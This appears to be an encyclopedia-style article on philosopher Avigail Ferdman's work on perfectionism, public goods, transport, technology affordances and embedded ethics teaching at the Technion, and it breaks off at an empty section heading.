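# Avigail Ferdman's career and work on human flourishing and technology

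## Doctorate and early work in political philosophy, to 2020

Avigail Ferdman is a political philosopher and technology ethicist at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa, where she heads the Technology Ethics Lab. She studies human flourishing, including what makes a good life and which surroundings, from streets and libraries to software, help people live one. Her work is known for the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) can weaken basic human capacities by taking over the activities that exercise them. She developed this claim from a theory she first applied to land use, parks and public funding.

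### Training and first post

Avigail Ferdman holds a PhD from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to her research fellow profile at the Samuel Neaman Institute. Neither the profile nor the author notes and acknowledgements in her early papers include the year, department or supervisor.

Ferdman's first documented post is a Berlin-Jerusalem Joint Post-Doctoral Fellowship in the Hebrew University's political science department, listed in the author note to her *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters* (2017). According to the note, she was writing about living well in the city and about how social institutions could promote the good life. She had already been working on these questions for some years. In *From Inevitable Establishment to Mutual Exclusion* (2017), she thanks audiences at a conference and a summer school, both in 2014, and several philosophers who commented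 on drafts, including George Sher, whose book *Beyond Neutrality* is a source for her account of value.

### Perfectionism and its rival

Perfectionism, in philosophy, is the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) lists Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and T. H. Green among its adherents. The variety of this list suggests that perfectionism by itself determines little about politics.

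Two people stand on the summit of Everest, one having climbed and the other having come by helicopter. They enjoy the same view, and if that is all they wanted, both are satisfied. They may have done equally well according to a theory that measures a life by pleasure or satisfied desire. A perfectionist thinks the climber has done better, because the ascent used the climber's body, judgement and determination, while the flight used almost none of the passenger's. Thomas Hurka, whose 1993 book *Perfectionism* is another of Ferdman's main sources, uses mountaineering to make a related point about games. Hurka and Tasioulas recount the philosopher Bernard Suits's view that the rules of a game forbid the most efficient means to its goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole by hand, and a mountaineer may not take a gondola or helicopter to the top.

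In *Bowling alone in the autonomous vehicle*, Ferdman (2022) follows the philosopher Gwen Bradford in holding that an achievement is worth more when it takes more effort. Ferdman calls the capacity to make that effort the capacity to will, and ranks it first because nobody develops the other capacities without it. Even friendship needs it, since friends have to be patient with each other at moments when they would rather disengage.

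By 2023 she had settled on a list of five capacities, which her entry on the academic directory PhilPeople gives as the capacities to know, create, be sociable, use the body and exercise the will. Her early papers are less precise. In the one on public goods, she uses a list of goods (knowledge, achievement, loving relationships, moral virtue and pleasure) and says that a life combining several of them is better than a life with only one.

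Ferdman distinguishes perfectionism from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which also focuses on what people are able to do and be. On her account, Sen and Nussbaum want people to have the opportunity, whether or not they use it, while perfectionists find the value in using it.

This view is contentious only when a government acts on it. Liberal neutrality is the principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over another, and Ferdman reports two reasons that its defenders, among them John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel, have given for it. First, a state that takes sides makes some citizens live by values foreign to them, and so fails to treat everyone with equal concern and respect. Second, reasonable people disagree about the good life and have no agreed way of finding out who is right. A neutralist may privately admire the climber,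 but does not want the state to rank the two ways up the mountain.

### Language, land and the limits of neutrality

Neutrality is simplest where the state can step back, as it can with religion by supporting no church and leaving faith to individuals. But courts, schools and tax offices have to operate in some language. People value their own language as part of a culture as well as a tool, so choosing one is not a technical matter.

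Will Kymlicka and Alan Patten, two liberal theorists of minority rights, think the state can establish a language and remain neutral if it does so for universal reasons, meaning reasons that bear on every citizen's interests whatever their idea of a good life. Patten's example is social mobility. A common language gives speakers of a minority language access to jobs and public life, and a government can give this reason without claiming that the common language is better than theirs.

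Ferdman at first accepts this for language, in order to show that it fails for land. People can speak two languages, immigrant parents can choose which to use at home, and a community can pay for tutors. Land is different because a road or a wind farm either occupies a site or does not, and a resident who prefers a different kind of city cannot create it in private. Planning rules also favour some ideals over others. A minimum lot size favours private home ownership, and requiring two parking spaces per residence favours a life organised around the car.

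Ferdman tests the appeal to universal reasons by imagining a planning board that has agreed to pursue mobility, an aim about as universal as any. If the board achieved this by subsidising cars and parking, it would also entrench a culture of driving alone, and so would be choosing a way of life, even if no one said so. If it preferred public transport and had to take people's homes to build the line, the owners could appeal to their autonomy, their integrity and the basic human need for a home, while commuters could point to the hour a day they lose over a working lifetime. These are all universal reasons, and they conflict. To decide between them, the board must judge whether the lost hour is an inconvenience or a serious harm, and Ferdman thinks it cannot do that without some view of what matters in a life.

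Ferdman then returns to language and finds the same problem. Self-determination is a reason to give minority languages official support. But if the state supports them because they are valuable in themselves, their speakers may have a duty to keep them alive, which conflicts with the freedom to assimilate. Some languages also have too few speakers for the state to afford full services in them, and she argues that wherever the state draws the line, it will have no universal reason for drawing it there. David Miller, another political philosopher, defends a common language as a value that holds a community together, but a minority can say the same of its own language. In each case there are universal reasons on both sides, and something else has to settle the matter. Ferdman states her conclusion about language more tentatively than the one about land.

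Ferdman's argument is weakest on procedure. Hillel Steiner suggested to her that a vote, a lottery or an auction could make the decision. She answers that procedures are not neutral either, because people disagree about which are fair just as they disagree about the good life. This answer may prove too much, since it would mean neutrality fails for every political decision, a conclusion she does not want to defend in this paper. She says her result also stands for someone who wants neutrality only about the good life, not about justice. But that person can accept a fair vote between road and railway without any official judging which makes for the better life. A narrower point survives the objection and is still awkward for neutralists. People who lose the vote cannot go on living the other way on the same land, whereas people whose language loses can at least speak it at home.

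### Paying for what not everyone wants

The problem also arises in public spending. All taxpayers help fund humanities departments and national parks, but unlike clean air and national security, these do not serve everyone, or do not serve everyone equally. Ferdman calls them "non-universal public goods". In *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods*, Bieber and de Jongh credit her with introducing the term.

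On the liberal accounts she criticises, funding for a good depends on how many people want it and what it costs. Groups subsidise each other, so lovers of the humanities help to pay for bicycle lanes and cyclists help to pay for the humanities. Each group's good receives a share in proportion to the group's numbers. If a hundred taxpayers each pay one unit into a fund, and eighty want sports grounds while twenty want a national park, the park's share is twenty units. A park that costs thirty units would therefore not be funded.

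Even the twenty units depend on the eighty being willing to share. David Miller expects that willingness to be greatest in a homogeneous society, where groups also moderate their demands. Ferdman objects that many societies are not homogeneous. In a divided society, the majority may feel no solidarity with the park's supporters, and an account that relies on solidarity then gives the majority no reason to share.

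But a generous majority might make up the missing ten units, reasoning that small groups always lose under a proportional rule. Ferdman imagines a minority of physicists who want a facility like LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. She then replaces the physicists with people whose purpose in life is to count blades of grass, an example she takes from Rawls, and supposes that fields of grass are expensive. If belonging to a small group with an expensive preference is what justifies public funding, the grass-counters have as good a claim as the physicists. Accounts of this kind treat all preferences for public goods as morally innocent, so they provide no basis for distinguishing the two claims.

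They also treat preferences as all that matters, which a less generous majority can exploit. Dworkin held that people should pay for their own expensive tastes, so that beer drinkers do not pay for other people's champagne. A majority can call the park or the humanities department an expensive taste too. If it then closes because too few current taxpayers want it, nobody has grounds for complaint on this account.

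Ferdman's remedy is to count a good's intrinsic value, its value apart from any further use, alongside the number of people who want it. Her best argument concerns how preferences form. Nagel had argued that reasonable people recognise the value of great art and that the state should therefore support it. Michael Kessler replied that this does not follow, because love is valuable too and nobody thinks the state should give money to happily married couples. Ferdman answers that when goods such as art and libraries disappear, people lose the ability to appreciate them, so those who grow up without public libraries will not ask for any. Present demand is therefore a poor guide to what is worth funding, since it is partly a result of past funding.

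How often this happens is an empirical question, and she offers little evidence. Her main case, from Nussbaum, is the Chicago Children's Choir, which brings music to 3,000 children, 80% of them below the poverty line, in a city that had severely cut arts funding in its schools. The children discover something they would not have known to want, as we would expect from the argument. But the choir is a philanthropic body that stepped in where the state had withdrawn, which gives some support to Kessler's taxpayer, who trusts that someone will keep valuable things going. The timing is also odd, because taxpayers are supposed to recognise the value of the humanities as a result of the funding, so reluctant taxpayers have the justification only after they have paid.

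Two further arguments depend less on prediction. In one, Disney offers a very large sum to dismantle Stonehenge and rebuild it in California, and the British government would distribute the money to reduce inequality. Ferdman thinks the British would still have reason to refuse, because the monument has a value where it stands that no payment can replace. The other argument is that a good can benefit people who had no prior interest in it. The proportional rule rests on the assumption that only opera lovers benefit from opera and only cyclists from bicycle lanes, but an open library attracts people who never asked for one. This is a reason to fund the library rather than book vouchers or the grass fields. Ferdman admits that opera reaches fewer newcomers than a bicycle lane does, and that she has no formula for ranking goods that do equally well. In such cases, after considering the goods'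 value, she would fall back on equality, efficiency or even-handed treatment.

### From well-being to what people owe each other

At the end of the paper on neutrality, Ferdman suggests that society should accommodate preferences people do not yet have but could develop in the right surroundings. She concedes that the idea is perfectionist and leaves its defence for another occasion. Two later papers move towards such a defence.

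*Perfectionist public space* (2018) is about groups, particularly multiculturalists and conservatives, that compete for the same streets and squares. Some views will crowd out others, and the state needs a criterion for when that is legitimate. The liberal answer is that public space should reflect the plurality of values in society. Ferdman finds "pluralism" too ambiguous to decide a case, and asks instead whether crowding out a view might harm the development and exercise of people's capacities. In a dispute over a minaret, which is among the paper's keywords, one would then compare what worshippers lose without it with what their neighbours lose by its presence. A dislike of change would count for little unless the change deprived somebody of an opportunity to develop or exercise their capacities. The criterion also distinguishes the kinds of conservatism that may legitimately give way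 in public space from those that may prevail. It will satisfy only people who already accept that capacities are what matters, and many religious conservatives and many liberals do not.

Perfectionists usually offer an account of well-being, of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. In *A perfectionist basic structure*, Ferdman (2019) argues that they should also have a view about what people owe each other. In her view, people owe each other a basic structure in which everyone can develop their capacities in meaningful ways. "Basic structure" is Rawls's term for the main social institutions, which together shape people's prospects in life. Ferdman argues that this structure has to allow a diversity of life experiences and provide what she calls open-minded environments.

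That phrase comes from the political theorist Michael Walzer. An open-minded space serves many uses, including unforeseen ones, and the people in it tolerate and sometimes take an interest in what others are doing there. A single-minded space serves one purpose, and people hurry through it. Space matters to justice because it affects how people develop their capacities. A capacity needs something to set it going and then regular exercise, or it withers. As Ferdman later restated the argument, material and social surroundings provide the occasions for both, and their effects accumulate because the capacities people have already developed influence what they take up next. If society leaves this to chance, the rich can buy stimulating surroundings and the lucky are born into them, and both gain an unfair advantage. This dependence on surroundings is also why Ferdman later refused to treat the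 loss of skills to AI as a personal failing.

Ferdman's political view is closer to Sen's and Nussbaum's than her definition of perfectionism suggests. She thinks value lies in exercising a capacity, but that institutions can fairly distribute only the opportunity to exercise it, as a city does when it builds a library.

### Paternalism and disagreement

The standard objection to a perfectionist state is that it is paternalistic, because it decides for adults what is good for them, and disrespectful, because it overrides the considered views of those who disagree. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, observes that the threat to liberty depends on which things a version of perfectionism counts as good, and that a version which includes autonomy will favour freedom. Ferdman cannot use that defence as it stands, because her five capacities do not include autonomy by name, and the capacity to will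 is a capacity for effort, which a person can exercise in a life somebody else has chosen.

Drawing on the philosopher David Enoch, Ferdman replies to the charge of disrespect that the paternalistic state is the one that keeps contested ideals out of public debate. Such a state treats people's principled convictions as preferences to be managed rather than answered. She argues that planning decisions rest on ideas of the good life in any case, so officials should state those ideas openly and let citizens debate them, even if no policy or procedure will satisfy everyone. On public goods, she holds that the state should not interfere in anyone's friendships or love life, but may support the clubs, libraries and swimming pools where people meet. She treats a good's intrinsic value as one consideration in a budget, with the most weight when the good is at risk of disappearing.

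This is a good answer to the complaint about disrespect in debate. It is a weaker answer to someone who argued, lost and now has to pay for a humanities department. Ferdman can reply that the department makes no one study anything, that its benefits spread, and that neutralists also tax people for things they do not want. A committed neutralist will respond that being taxed for clean air is different from being taxed for somebody else's ideal, which leaves the original disagreement unresolved.

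### The volume with Margaret Kohn

The paper on public goods was part of a joint project. In it, Ferdman thanks Kessler, the University of Toronto political theorist Margaret Kohn, and participants in a workshop on public goods and solidarity held in Toronto in May 2016. She and Kohn edited a special issue of the *Critical Review of International Social and Political Philosophy*, published in print in September 2018. In their introduction, *The theory and politics of solidarity and public goods*, Ferdman and Kohn (2018) present solidarity as dependent on public goods such as education, healthcare and transport. They warn that these goods can also cause injustice when they are provided without regard for individual autonomy or when they entrench the majority's preferences. The contributors drew on different theories. Kessler defended arts funding within a liberal framework and Ferdman within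 a perfectionist one, while others wrote on racial solidarity, economic competition, property and the clean-up of contaminated land.

Routledge reissued the collection as a book, *Solidarity and Public Goods* (2021), which PhilPeople dates to 2020. By then Ferdman was Environmental Policy Fellow at Israel's National Economic Council, working on climate change policy, according to the author note on the publisher's page for Ferdman and Kohn, which gives no dates for the fellowship. The note lists public goods, disruptive technologies and active mobility (walking and cycling) among the subjects on which she had published.

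## From transport to the ethics of technology, 2021 to 2024

Ferdman had linked the development of people's capacities to their surroundings, which include the journey to work. Between 2020 and 2024 she applied this idea first to streets, then to driverless cars, and then to digital technology in general.

### Two measures of one commute

Transport researchers often study well-being by asking travellers how they feel. In the survey behind *Walking (and cycling) to well-being*, people who commuted on foot or by bicycle scored much higher on health, confidence and positive mood, but cyclists also reported more fear and distress. In *Well-being and mobility*, Ferdman (2021) proposes also counting objective well-being, meaning what people achieve in knowledge, health, friendship and other parts of life by developing their capacities. The value of these achievements does not depend on people's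 mood or attitudes.

Suppose a woman cycles to work and is nervous of the traffic all the way. A satisfaction survey would count her fear against the trip. Ferdman's measure would give the trip credit for her physical effort, what she notices about the streets, and the glances she exchanges with a pedestrian to settle who goes first, whether or not she enjoys any of it. If she switched to a comfortable car, her satisfaction might rise while her objective well-being fell. The two measures also suggest different remedies, because a protected cycle lane and a more comfortable car might both improve the survey score, but only the lane would keep her cycling.

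Ferdman makes the same case for pedestrians in *Walking and Its Contribution to Objective Well-Being*, where she argues that walking, unlike driving, gives people chances to learn, create, meet others and exercise the will. She counts a walk as a modest achievement, since choosing it over the car takes some willpower. These benefits are hard for planners to measure because a commuter's report of her own satisfaction does not show how far her capacities have developed.

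### Who owns the driverless car

In *Corporate ownership of automated vehicles*, published in *Transport Reviews*, Ferdman (2020) considers what follows if companies own driverless cars and earn money from passengers' attention. The companies would profit from showing passengers personalised content, and would earn more the longer passengers stayed in the car. They would therefore have a reason to prolong trips, which would worsen congestion. Passengers would also find it harder to use the time productively, and if the companies sold subscriptions without the targeted content, only some people could afford them.

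Ferdman presents this as speculation. A company that charges by the trip has the opposite incentive, because a car on a detour cannot pick up the next customer, so her prediction holds only if passengers' attention is worth more than the lost fares. One part of the scenario, a large company fleet, now exists, though that is not evidence that anyone's trip has become longer. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) describes the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, as ubiquitous in parts of some cities. One of its authors rode in a Waymo that could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room.

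### The passenger's life

*Bowling alone in the autonomous vehicle*, which appeared online in 2022, examines how ordinary rides in driverless cars affect the people inside. Much of the philosophical writing on these cars instead concerns crashes, particularly whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone. Ferdman grants that driverless cars may cause fewer accidents, relieve people of the stress of driving and carry those who cannot drive. But she worries about a future in which most people ride alone, which she considers plausible but does not predict. She cites research finding that people who switch from their own cars to Uber and Lyft tend to choose solo rides for speed, comfort and privacy. Companies may prefer solo rides too, because they can tailor advertising and routes to one passenger but not to a busload.

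Ferdman takes her standard for judging technology from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary tank in which electrodes would give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel. Nozick thought we should refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not only feel as if we had done them. Ferdman concludes that technology should help people use their senses and bodies and develop their capacities. The driverless car is a much milder case, since the passenger really does reach the office, though without doing anything to get there.

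She then considers three capacities. The first is the capacity to know, which on Hurka's account people exercise best when they use general principles to explain many particular facts. A pedestrian or cyclist gathers such facts with every sense and with a moving body, while a passenger has only sight and sound. Ferdman accepts that a passenger could read a book instead, and may learn more from it than from the street, but she doubts that this will happen often, because screens in the car will compete for the passenger's attention.

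Her argument about sociability is partly about strangers. Pedestrians make eye contact, read each other's gestures and trust each other to follow unwritten rules, and she thinks this practice develops moral understanding. A passenger alone in a driverless car takes no part in it. She admits that friendship is a harder case, since a passenger could talk to friends online during the ride. Drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, she answers that social media lets people leave a conversation as soon as it bores them, so they get little practice in patience. This is a fair point about scrolling through a feed, but it hardly applies to an hour's phone call with an old friend.

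The capacity to will matters most to the argument, because the passenger needs it to pick up the book or make the call. People overestimate their power to resist temptation, and companies that sell attention design their products to exploit this weakness. If that is the problem, though, it comes more from the business model than from the automation. Banning advertising screens in driverless cars would remove much of the threat to knowledge and will, but the passenger would still be just as cut off from people on the street.

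The argument also depends on what the ride replaces. Ferdman mostly compares it with walking and cycling, where the loss is clearest. Somebody who now drives alone is already cut off from the street, as she acknowledges, and would gain free hands and time. She expects driverless cars to make matters worse chiefly by drawing people away from public transport. She also limits the argument to the ride itself, which leaves out what people do on arrival. Someone who cannot drive may be making the trip entirely to see a friend. The paper therefore gives a reason to resist one kind of driverless future, but not an overall verdict on driverless travel.

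### Affordances

In *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances*, Ferdman (2023) turns this way of thinking into a general framework. The paper appeared online in December 2023 and in the 2024 volume of *Philosophy & Technology*. Its central term comes from James Gibson, who in 1979 used "affordances" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. Ferdman adopts a later definition, "an action possibility formed by the relationship between an agent and its environment". Most adults can climb a staircase that someone in a wheelchair cannot, and an app can likewise offer different things to different users.

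She combines this idea with Gwen Bradford's account of flourishing, in which a capacity makes an activity possible and the activity produces an output. A person who weighs the evidence on a question uses the capacity to know, and the proper output is knowledge. The output alone is not enough, as in the example of the helicopter passenger on Everest. Ferdman adds affordance as the first stage, so the chain runs from affordance to capacity, activity and output. Surroundings influence which capacities people use, and so how well their lives go.

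For a perfectionist, the value lies in using a capacity, so surroundings must do more than leave every option open. People seldom think of an action that nothing around them suggests, and even when they have several options, some stand out more than others. Social media platforms, for example, don't forbid long, considerate replies, but users will seldom think of writing one if nothing on the platform suggests it. Unused capacities also weaken, so people who ignore an opportunity for years may no longer be able to take it.

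Ferdman thinks the usual advice to have more self-control is insufficient when companies design products to wear self-control down. Vallor counts self-control among the virtues people need to live well with technology. Ferdman wants surroundings that encourage people to use their capacities, and she treats creating them as a collective responsibility that calls for political institutions.

This goes further than her earlier view that institutions can fairly distribute only opportunities. People can decline what they are encouraged to do, so encouragement is not compulsion, but somebody still has to decide what to encourage, which is open to the charge of paternalism. A possible answer draws on her argument about planning boards. A company that displays a score beside every remark already encourages one way of talking, so leaving the design alone is not neutral either.

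### From a "like" button to a worse life

That score is also Ferdman's best example of the whole chain. X, formerly Twitter, attaches a public measure of popularity to what people write. Because the score is simple and easy to compare, posting whatever will earn more likes is the action that stands out. In ordinary conversation, people use their capacity for sociability by paying attention to a particular person and responding with some subtlety. Someone writing for likes needs little of this and may start to see other people as sources of points. The activity becomes posting for a score, which produces talk with little depth or moral attention.

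Ferdman builds on the analysis of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who locates the harm in people's goals, because users who once wanted understanding come to want popularity. She adds a second harm, to people's capacity for subtle conversation. If they get too little practice, they may become worse at it, and that loss could remain even after they tired of chasing likes.

Ferdman calls the absence of flourishing "privation" and gives two reasons for thinking that it can be bad in itself, rather than just making a life less good than it might have been. The first comes from Antti Kauppinen, who considers children kept ignorant by a totalitarian state. They may be happy and successful, but they lack understanding and falsely believe that they have it, and happiness does not make up for this. The second, from David Machek, is that an undeveloped capacity is a waste, and that waste is bad apart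 from the loss of whatever the capacity would have produced.

The argument from waste is harder to accept. Everyone leaves most of their potential undeveloped, and a violinist who never learns chemistry has not obviously had a worse life. Ferdman could reply that she means broad capacities, and that the violinist uses plenty of them. But she sets aside the question of how much exercise is enough, so her framework gives no way to judge when a heavy user of X has passed from a thinner social life to a bad one. Whether habits from X carry over into life offline is an empirical question, and here she relies mainly on other scholars' warnings. The effects also vary between people, and she notes that online contact may give some neurodivergent or socially anxious people a better chance to exercise their social capacities than meeting face to face.

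### Machines that take over the activity

Some products make using a capacity unnecessary, rather than changing how people use it as a like button does. Ferdman's main example is ChatGPT. She quotes the writer Ted Chiang, who says that a first draft is an original idea expressed poorly and that the writer's dissatisfaction with it guides the rewriting. Someone who starts from generated text skips that process. However good the text is, it adds nothing to the user's flourishing, because the user did not exercise the capacity needed to write it.

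She does not think every use is like this. A writer who asks ChatGPT for objections to a draft may be doing creative work, and she leaves open which kind of use will prevail. The answer depends partly on circumstances outside the software. Students who would like to write their own essays may feel they have to use ChatGPT if failing a course means falling into poverty.

Ferdman also returns to driverless cars, this time considering people other than their passengers. Cities may give the cars dedicated lanes and keep pedestrians out of their way, and delivery robots may take up space on the pavement. This would make walking less attractive for people who never use either, an example of what she would later call a capacity-hostile environment.

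Ferdman raises the objection that a person who has a robot deliver the shopping could spend the saved time at the gym, and a person who lets ChatGPT write could compose music. She answers that repeated activities become practices, and that practices change what everyone else can do. If fewer people walk to the shops, a city has less reason to provide for walking, and even those who would like to walk come to depend on deliveries. Her argument shows how a convenience could lead to a general loss, but not that it usually does, and she describes her discussion of both technologies as speculative.

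### The exchange with Wittingslow

In February 2024, Ryan Wittingslow, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, published a commentary on Ferdman's framework, *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function*. He admires the framework but finds it too narrow, arguing that she gives no good reason to confine it to digital technology. Staircases and hammers also have affordances, and he is unconvinced that those of software differ in kind.

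Some philosophers of engineering explain what an object is for by its designer's plan for using it. They can say that a Tomahawk cruise missile is a good bomb, meaning that it does what its makers intended, but they have no way to ask whether it is a good thing to have or use. Wittingslow also suggests that a broader version of Ferdman's framework could help here, because we can use it to ask whether an object helps people develop and exercise their capacities. The suggestion works better for cars, kitchens and phones than for the missile. A perfectionist can say that bombing destroys its victims' capacities along with their lives, but this seems a roundabout explanation of why killing them is wrong.

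In her reply the following month, *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances*, Ferdman (2024) concedes the main point, that there is no analytic distinction between digital and other technology, so the framework applies to a hammer as well as to an app. But she defends a moral reason to look at digital technology first. It spreads very quickly, and she thinks that, as companies now design it, it does more than other technology to narrow people's opportunities to use their capacities.

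Navigation apps are her clearest example. People who find their own way through a city have to gather information and fit it into a picture of the whole, which they don't need to do when following an app's instructions. The app saves time and reduces stress, but its users may lose an ability they no longer practise, and she cites neuroscience research suggesting that navigation skills decline with disuse. She adds that fitness apps and social media lead people to value what is easy to count, and that products designed to be effortless or addictive weaken the will. She fears that people will lose capacities and also stop caring about them. She calls the loss "capacity deskilling" to distinguish it from the loss of trade skills.

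Ferdman offers this as a sketch, and her own earlier work is the best evidence against it. In that work she had blamed cars and parking rules, which are not digital, for entrenching a way of life. Software may well spread faster than roads did, and it reaches activities that roads mostly did not affect, such as writing and conversation. But to show that software narrows people's lives more than the car has, she would need to compare the two, and she does not do so in the reply.

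## Teaching, grants and collaborations at the Technion

By 2022 Ferdman was also teaching ethics to future engineers. She has since combined this teaching with grant-funded research and policy work.

### Posts

Ferdman is a research fellow in the Technion's Department of Humanities and Arts. For many years the department mainly taught languages, humanities and the arts to science and engineering students. According to the Technion's *About the Department*, the department began to expand in 2020 with a research unit on the history, philosophy and ethics of science and technology, and was taking on new research fellows. The Technion does not give the date of Ferdman's appointment, but she appears in its 2022 teaching tables.

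She also helps to run the department's Embedded Ethics programme, which began in 2022. She is its "co-leader" according to her Technion profile, while the Samuel Neaman Institute, a policy research institute at the Technion, writes that she "leads" it. According to the institute's profile of her, she also heads the Technology Ethics Lab and is a research fellow at the institute. The profile gives no start date for either role, but the lab was advertising for a researcher by June 2024, and by August 2025 Ferdman was recruiting for a position shared between the institute and her department.

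### Ethics inside a technical course

Embedded ethics means teaching ethics inside science and engineering courses instead of in a separate course. At the Technion, the instructor of a technical course and a teacher from the humanities department choose ethical questions raised by the course material and plan a session on them. The Technion's *Embedded Ethics* page describes the method as habituation, the slow process of acquiring a skill or virtue through practice. Students who meet these questions in several courses should get used to asking which technologies are worth developing, as well as how to develop them.

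The Technion's 2022 tables for *Artificial Intelligence* and *Medicine* include these four sessions:

| Humanities teacher | Course and instructor | Subject of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Uri Eran | Introduction to Machine Learning, Yonatan Belinkov | Gender bias in language software |
| Avigail Ferdman | Advanced Topics in Computer Science 8, Nir Rosenfeld | Explicit and implicit values in learning systems |
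| Lotem Elber-Dorozko | Algorithms and Applications in Computer Vision, Lihi Zelnik | Bias, and the use and misuse of new technologies |
| Noa Lahav Ayalon | Laboratory course on brain-body interactions, Asya Rolls | Body and soul in Western philosophy |

Eran's session is closely related to what the students are learning to build. They look at how software completes sentences and analogies in Hebrew and English, then discuss two kinds of harm: portraying a group in a demeaning way, and giving it less than its share of something, such as jobs. Lahav Ayalon's session is further from engineering ethics and covers ideas about body and soul from ancient Greece to the early modern period.

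Ferdman's session starts from the claim that learning systems, meaning software that improves with data, depend on ideas about what is good. Her examples include a transport app that offers poorer people more expensive trips and a recommendation system that exploits users' weaknesses although its designers meant well. If a programmer trains a film service to maximise viewing time, the explicit aim may be to please viewers, but another hour of viewing also counts as a success even if the viewer had meant to go to bed. Ferdman had made a similar point about planning boards that favour the car.

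### What engineers should learn

In *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* (2024), Ferdman and Emanuele Ratti, then a philosopher at the University of Bristol, find two faults in embedded ethics as universities often teach it. The first is that the learning goals are unclear. A session might introduce concepts, explain professional duties or train a skill, and teachers often don't decide which. Students may then treat ethics as a hurdle to clear before they can get on with their work.

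The second fault is confusing how an engineer should behave with how society should arrange things. A programmer can be responsible for a particular line of code. But advice about personal conduct doesn't help much when a large system, built by many people, does harm that no single one of them is to blame for.

Ferdman and Ratti propose dividing a course module into three parts, which they call ethical, moral and political. They use "ethical" in an unusual sense, from the Greek *ethos*, to mean the habit that the teaching should form. People become honest or fair by practising, much as they become good skiers, so Ferdman and Ratti think teachers should plan exercises that give students this practice. They concede that a few sessions cannot produce a full virtue, so they aim for "moral attention", the ability to see that a technical choice affects other people's lives, and "civic attention",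 the ability to see how it affects institutions and the distribution of power.

Their running example is a module on driverless cars, taught by an imaginary computer scientist and an imaginary philosopher. In the moral part, students design a data set for training a car to avoid accidents and look for links between the victims' ethnicity and other variables. They then build three predictive models, each leaving out race and related variables in a different way, and compare the results. They also face a dilemma that Elber-Dorozko suggested, in which developers with limited resources must choose between training the car to recognise pedestrians with darker skin, whom it would otherwise hit disproportionately often, and reducing accidents overall.

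Students discuss such cases using four principles from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Ferdman and Ratti reply to the common objection that such principles don't help when they conflict by arguing that students can make each one more specific, asking who must do what, for whom and by what means, until the conflict disappears. They admit that some conflicts will remain, and think this is worth teaching to engineers, who are used to problems with an accepted range of solutions.

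The political part covers what happens when every car follows the same rule. A rule that seems harmless in one car may put a particular group at greater risk across a whole city, even if no engineer intended it. Students also consider what entitles engineers to distribute risk among road users. Society might settle this by a vote, by an expert panel, or by public reason, the standard that political decisions be justified to citizens by reasons they can accept despite their disagreements. Public reason is Rawls's idea and is usually associated with the liberal neutrality that Ferdman had criticised, but in the module students debate it as only one possible answer.

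The division between moral and political questions is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper calls deciding what counts as a fair algorithm "essentially a political question" because it means choosing between competing values, but it puts the dilemma about pedestrians, which is also such a choice, in the moral part. One possible reply is that students should look at the same case in both ways, which fits the paper's emphasis on attention. But then the distinction is more useful for planning a discussion than for sorting problems into two kinds.

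The authors acknowledge that the political part is harder to connect with technical work. Students can write a principle of fairness into an algorithm, but doing so doesn't give them the authority to impose it. In a shorter piece for the European Society for Engineering Education, Ratti and Ferdman discuss students who feel powerless for this reason. An employee of a company that puts speed first may know what is right but be unable to do it. Ratti and Ferdman want students to move from asking "what would you do?" to "what needs to change?", and they suggest objecting to intrusive surveillance, refusing to work for bad actors and taking collective action. These suggestions are reasonable, but a junior engineer who follows them may need legal protection or the support of colleagues, which a course cannot provide.

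### Evidence that the teaching works

In their 2024 paper, Ferdman and Ratti treat the effectiveness of embedded ethics as an open question and cite a few recent attempts to measure it. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis are more confident in *Embedded Ethics in CS*, a report on their own teaching at Virginia Tech. They write that earlier research shows ethical issues are better taught together with the related technical content. This supports choosing embedded sessions over a separate course, but it doesn't show whether graduates later build anything differently.

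Ferdman and Ratti do not recommend a particular way to assess students, and the ability they want to teach is difficult to test because students in a session on bias know they are supposed to find some. A better test would be whether they notice bias months later, in an ordinary programming assignment where nobody has mentioned ethics. The Technion's page lists the programme's aims but no results.

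It is also unclear who should teach the ethics sessions. A philosopher knows the subject, but bringing one in may suggest that ethics isn't part of an engineer's job. Having an engineer teach shows that it is, but the engineer must first learn enough philosophy to teach it well. Ferdman and Ratti think researchers should test which arrangement works better.

### The Notre Dame–IBM grant

On 22 April 2024 the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, which IBM funds at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, announced its awards for research on the ethics of large-scale AI models. Ferdman's project, "Large Language Models and a Well-Rounded Approach to Human Flourishing", was one of 17 chosen. The projects shared $942,117, according to *2024 CFP Projects* (2025), the programme of a forum held in January 2025. Neither the announcement nor the programme gives Ferdman's share, but the lab's *2023-2024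 Call for Proposals* set a maximum of $60,000 per project.

The lab paired each team with a Notre Dame faculty member. Ferdman's partner was the philosopher Don Howard. She and Ratti had already cited him for the ideal that developers, executives and regulators should share ethical responsibility instead of leaving it to specialists.

The project applied Ferdman's earlier framework to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In the abstract, published on the lab's *Call for Proposals* page, she plans to examine features such as text generation, fast data analysis and the user interface. She would ask which affordances each offers the user, and whether these help people exercise their capacities in a well-rounded way. She presents this as an addition to AI ethics research that focuses on risks and harms. She names four of her five capacities in the abstract and leaves out the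 capacity to use the body, which had been central to her work on walking and cycling.

Ferdman was on the labour panel at the January 2025 forum. The programme also lists Leora Sung of the Technion on the project team. *Empathetic Large Language Models, the social capacities and human flourishing* (2025), a paper from the grant, is about AI companions and acknowledges the lab's support. According to the Neaman Institute, the grant also covers AI and the common good, a subject of Ferdman's later work.

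### Two postdoctoral posts

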